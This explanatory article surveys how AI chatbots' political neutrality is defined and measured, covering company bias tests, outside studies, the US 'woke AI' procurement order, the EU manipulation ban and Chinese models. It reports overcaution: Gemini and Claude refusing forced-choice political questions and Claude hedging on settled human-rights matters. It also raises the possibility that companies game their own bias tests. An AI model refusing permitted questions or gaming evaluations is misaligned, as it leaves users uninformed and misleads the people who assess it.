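| Declining | The chatbot does not discuss political disputes and suggests looking elsewhere |
| Balancing the sides | Beijing claims the island and Taiwan's government rejects the claim, with each side's reasons at similar length |
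| Following expert consensus | The People's Republic has never governed Taiwan, which has its own elected government and army, but legal scholars disagree about whether it is a state |
| Matching the user's country | In Shanghai, yes. In Washington, that the US government acknowledges Beijing's claim without endorsing it |
| Treating mirrored requests equally | Anyone who asks for the case that Taiwan is part of China, or for the case that it is not, gets an equally good essay |

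Declining to answer is the easiest standard of neutrality to check, but it leaves the user uninformed. It also favors one side if a model declines the other side's questions more often, as Chinese models do on subjects their government controls.

Presenting different sides tells the user more but can make settled questions look open. Fisher and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which include freedom from slavery and torture. The researchers wanted direct answers, but the model presented a range of views in 68.8% of its answers. Following expert consensus avoids this mistake on matters of fact, such as who governs Taiwan, but experts have no special authority on who ought to govern it.

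A model that matched its answers to opinion in the user's country would let a government that controls the press decide what its citizens hear, even though matching may look like respect for local opinion. Models already lean towards this kind of matching when they answer more favourably about such a government in its own language.

Under the mirrored standard, a developer doesn't have to decide who is right. But a model could write equally good essays for both sides and still take one side whenever someone asks the question directly. It could also pass by defending a false claim as skilfully as a true one. DeliberationBench uses deliberative polls as another standard.

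Fisher and colleagues also consider neutrality across all the chatbots on the market, an idea that suits the supplier view. For a question x and n models, they require the answers to vary by more than some threshold k:

Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k

If half the models score −1 on a left–right scale and half score +1, the average is 0 and the variance is 1. The market would look balanced, but anyone who used only one chatbot would get slanted answers.

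### How companies measure slant

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, whose wording ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". A version of GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1, based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

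OpenAI reports worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, two older models, and says its GPT-5 models score about 30% lower. Neutral or mildly slanted questions produced little bias, and charged ones produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal wording biased the answers more than charged conservative wording did.

OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. That is a share of all answers, including those about recipes and computer code. OpenAI did not say how many answers concerned politics, so the figure doesn't show how often someone who asks about politics gets a biased answer. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1% of the political answers could show bias, and if one in a thousand did, up to 10% could. The test also left out web search and focused on US English.

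Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests across 150 topics. The requests in each pair approached the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as healthcare policy from a Democratic and a Republican perspective. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of responses for even-handedness. A model that defended one side in three detailed paragraphs and the other in bullet points would get a low score.

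| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic used its own model as the judge, but it checked a sample of the grades with GPT-5, which agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. High agreement shows that the grading is consistent, but two models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes. Claude also had a system prompt that, according to Fortune (2025), told it to avoid unsolicited political opinions and use neutral terms. GPT-5 had no system prompt, which may explain part of its lower score.

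Anthropic has repeated the test on newer models, and its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for its predecessor, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came mainly on requests for humorous political stories or for help persuading someone. With scores this close to 100%, the test no longer distinguishes well between new models. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) restates the company's aim of neutrality and refers to the 2025 test, but gives no new scores.

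### What outsiders found

Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, ran an independent check in 2025 for *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* They gave the Political Compass Test and a 16-question Pew quiz to ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini and Grok, and to two chatbots from conservative social networks, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. They asked every question three times in new conversations and used the most common answer. If a chatbot refused to answer, they told it to pick an option, up to five times.

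The mainstream chatbots' answers leaned left, much as in a 2024 study, except that Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass. Most chatbots that refused to answer did so after one or two nudges, but Gemini always kept refusing and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. When asked to rate the two main US parties from 0 to 100, nearly every chatbot either gave both 50 or declined, but Arya gave the Democrats 20 and the Republicans 70.

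Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3% of requests in Anthropic's test. This is compatible with the Brookings result because Brookings asked for the model's own preferences, whereas Anthropic mostly asked for arguments, stories and analysis. A model can decline to say how it would vote and still write a speech for either party.

Brookings objects that outsiders cannot tell how companies built their tests or whether the companies could game them. That criticism applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, which has published its questions and grading instructions. But Brookings' own method is a forced-choice quiz, and it has the usual weaknesses of that format.

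Fisher and colleagues tested models' open-ended answers to US political questions. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99.3% of the time. Llama 3.3 took a side without acknowledging its bias in 8.1% of answers, and DeepSeek R1, the only Chinese model tested, did so in 20.8%. GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own, and people who checked a small sample reached only 75% agreement, so the gap between Llama and DeepSeek is more convincing than GPT-4o's near-perfect score.

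An even-handed answer can still be wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Because the 90% combines three kinds of failure, it doesn't show how common bias was.

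### The dispute within the United States

US conservatives have good evidence that most leading models lean left. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026) ("Trump administration targets 'woke AI' bias; tech industry questions whether the rules can work") describes a Washington Post analysis of models' answers on about 29 sensitive issues. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time. It never gave only right-leaning arguments. Some of the one-sided answers may follow the evidence, though it would be surprising if the evidence never favoured the right.

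Claude's high even-handedness scores don't contradict this result, because the mirrored test doesn't measure which side a model favours when the user doesn't ask for either. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, reports a study in which both Democrats and Republicans perceived a left-leaning bias in models. Prompting the models to be more neutral increased users' trust.

Grok shows how quickly an owner can change a model's politics. In July 2025, a user of the social network X asked it to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version named low birth rates instead. A New York Times analysis, cited by Brookings, found that Grok's answers moved to the right on more than half the questions between its May and July versions,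 especially on government and the economy. Pew's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal", so the changes did not affect all its answers equally.

#### The order on "woke AI"

President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. A model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. It must also be a nonpartisan tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). One of the order's examples of such bias is an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. A developer may still build in a political judgement if the user asks for it or can easily find out about it. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke its terms, the vendor pays for removing the model.

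The guidance that followed, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), was more restrained. It repeats the principle about dogmas but leaves out DEI. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that "woke" appears in the document only as part of the order's title, and compares the guidance to ordinary rules for high-risk contracts. Vendors must supply basic documents, such as a description of the model, and a way to report biased answers. For more sensitive uses, agencies can also request system prompts, bias tests and details of any training abroad. They can also ask what a developer changed to comply with a foreign government's rules, which could reveal the effects of Chinese law. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

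The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then tried to write the principles into contracts. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports objections from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to 商傳媒, an association representing Microsoft, OpenAI and other software companies argued that no vendor could guarantee perfect accuracy because models produce probable answers.

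*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version, which became mandatory on 19 October 2026, drops most of the wording about "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In a memo the next day, the Pentagon told military buyers that compliance with the White House rules was mandatory and gave them contract language to adapt, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

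#### Buyer or censor?

Critics see the order as state pressure on what models write. It lists critical race theory and systemic racism as examples of bias, but no conservative ideas. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told Will that officials could use "ideological content" as code for views they don't want. Companies are unlikely to train a separate model for the government, so a change made to win a federal contract could reach every user. Fisher and colleagues add that the US Constitution protects companies' speech as well as individuals', which limits how far the government can dictate content.

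The order's defenders reply that it covers only what the government buys. According to its text, the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in ...". A company that dislikes the terms can turn down the contract and keep its other customers. A Chinese company cannot opt out of its regulator's rules this way. Unlike censorship, the order also lets a company comply by disclosing its model's slant.

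This is a real difference, but a customer as large as the US government can apply pressure without passing a law. According to 商傳媒, Trump at one point told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company "woke". That dispute was about military use rather than political answers, but other companies could see that falling out with the government can hurt a company. So far, there is little sign that the order has changed the chatbots. Brookings found that none of the mainstream models except Grok had moved to the right, although it ran its test only months after the order. The Washington Post still found a strong left lean in 2026.

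### What the EU's ban on manipulation covers

The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation (Article 5) but does not require political balance. The ban applies to any developer that offers an AI system in the EU, including US and Chinese companies, and has no exemption for open-weight models.

The ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Regulators need not prove that the developer intended these effects. A separate clause bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a harmful way.

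A chatbot that invented threats of violence at polling stations to keep people from voting could plausibly break the ban. An answer that calls Taiwan a Chinese province probably would not, because although it might shift an opinion slightly, it would be hard to show which decision it changed or what harm followed. The same is true of the lean in GPT-4o's history summaries. The Act also classes systems intended to influence elections as high-risk and will impose stricter duties on them, but a general chatbot that answers voters' questions is not normally intended for that.

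### Testing, labelling or restricting Chinese models

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former head of AI diplomacy at the US State Department, proposes three steps for the US government. The first is to test every major Chinese model and publish the results quickly. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The article estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year.

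The second step is a set of standards for trustworthy models, covering security flaws and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". The standards would be voluntary at first, and cloud companies and federal buyers could later write them into contracts. Large US platforms already offer Chinese models with little checking. Microsoft, for example, says in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly, which include Chinese open-weight models.

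Finally, the Commerce Department could use the results to stop US companies from hosting particular Chinese models or sending data to their developers. It has used the same powers against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and against Chinese technology in internet-connected cars. The article opposes an immediate general ban, partly because no government can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

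The case for publishing test results is the strongest, since they would help buyers whatever they think of China. The case for the proposed standard on ideology is weaker because, like CAISI's score, it wouldn't measure a lean towards Washington. Just Security also states that CAISI has found closer alignment with the Party in each new Chinese model and in every language, but Kimi's near-zero scores in Spanish and Arabic don't fit that claim.

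Restrictions on hosting would leave other sources of slant in place, because companies could still run downloaded copies of Qwen themselves and US models would still repeat some Chinese state media. Rules for government purchases could be stricter. *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), by the US law firm Venable, describes a March draft that would have limited contractors to "American AI Systems".

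According to the article, labels on products that use Chinese models are meaningless without public test results. Experiments on users partly support this. Labelling a chatbot as Chinese had no detectable effect on its influence, but warning users about the direction of its bias did. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" for every model, whatever its origin. It would list how the model leans on different kinds of issue and the likely reasons, with separate versions for different countries and languages. This would tell users more than a label giving only the country of origin, but someone would still have to decide what counts as neutral.

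### Retraining Chinese models

Companies that want a cheap open-weight model without its politics can retrain it, but this only partly works. The retrained versions of Qwen that Ozerov tested, the Japanese models and NurAI all kept some of the original models' behaviour.

Attempts to change the politics of US chatbots have had similarly uneven results. Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question in the Brookings test, but when the researchers repeated the questions, it contradicted itself on 42.5% of them. Retraining seems to work best on the questions a developer thought to include, which may not cover a user's wording or language.

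Anyone who retrains a model must choose new answers for it. A developer who trained Qwen on GPT-5.5's answers, for example, might remove some of Beijing's positions on Taiwan but add GPT-5.5's lean on US politics. A good check would compare the original and retrained versions in several languages, using questions about both China and US politics that the developer had not seen.
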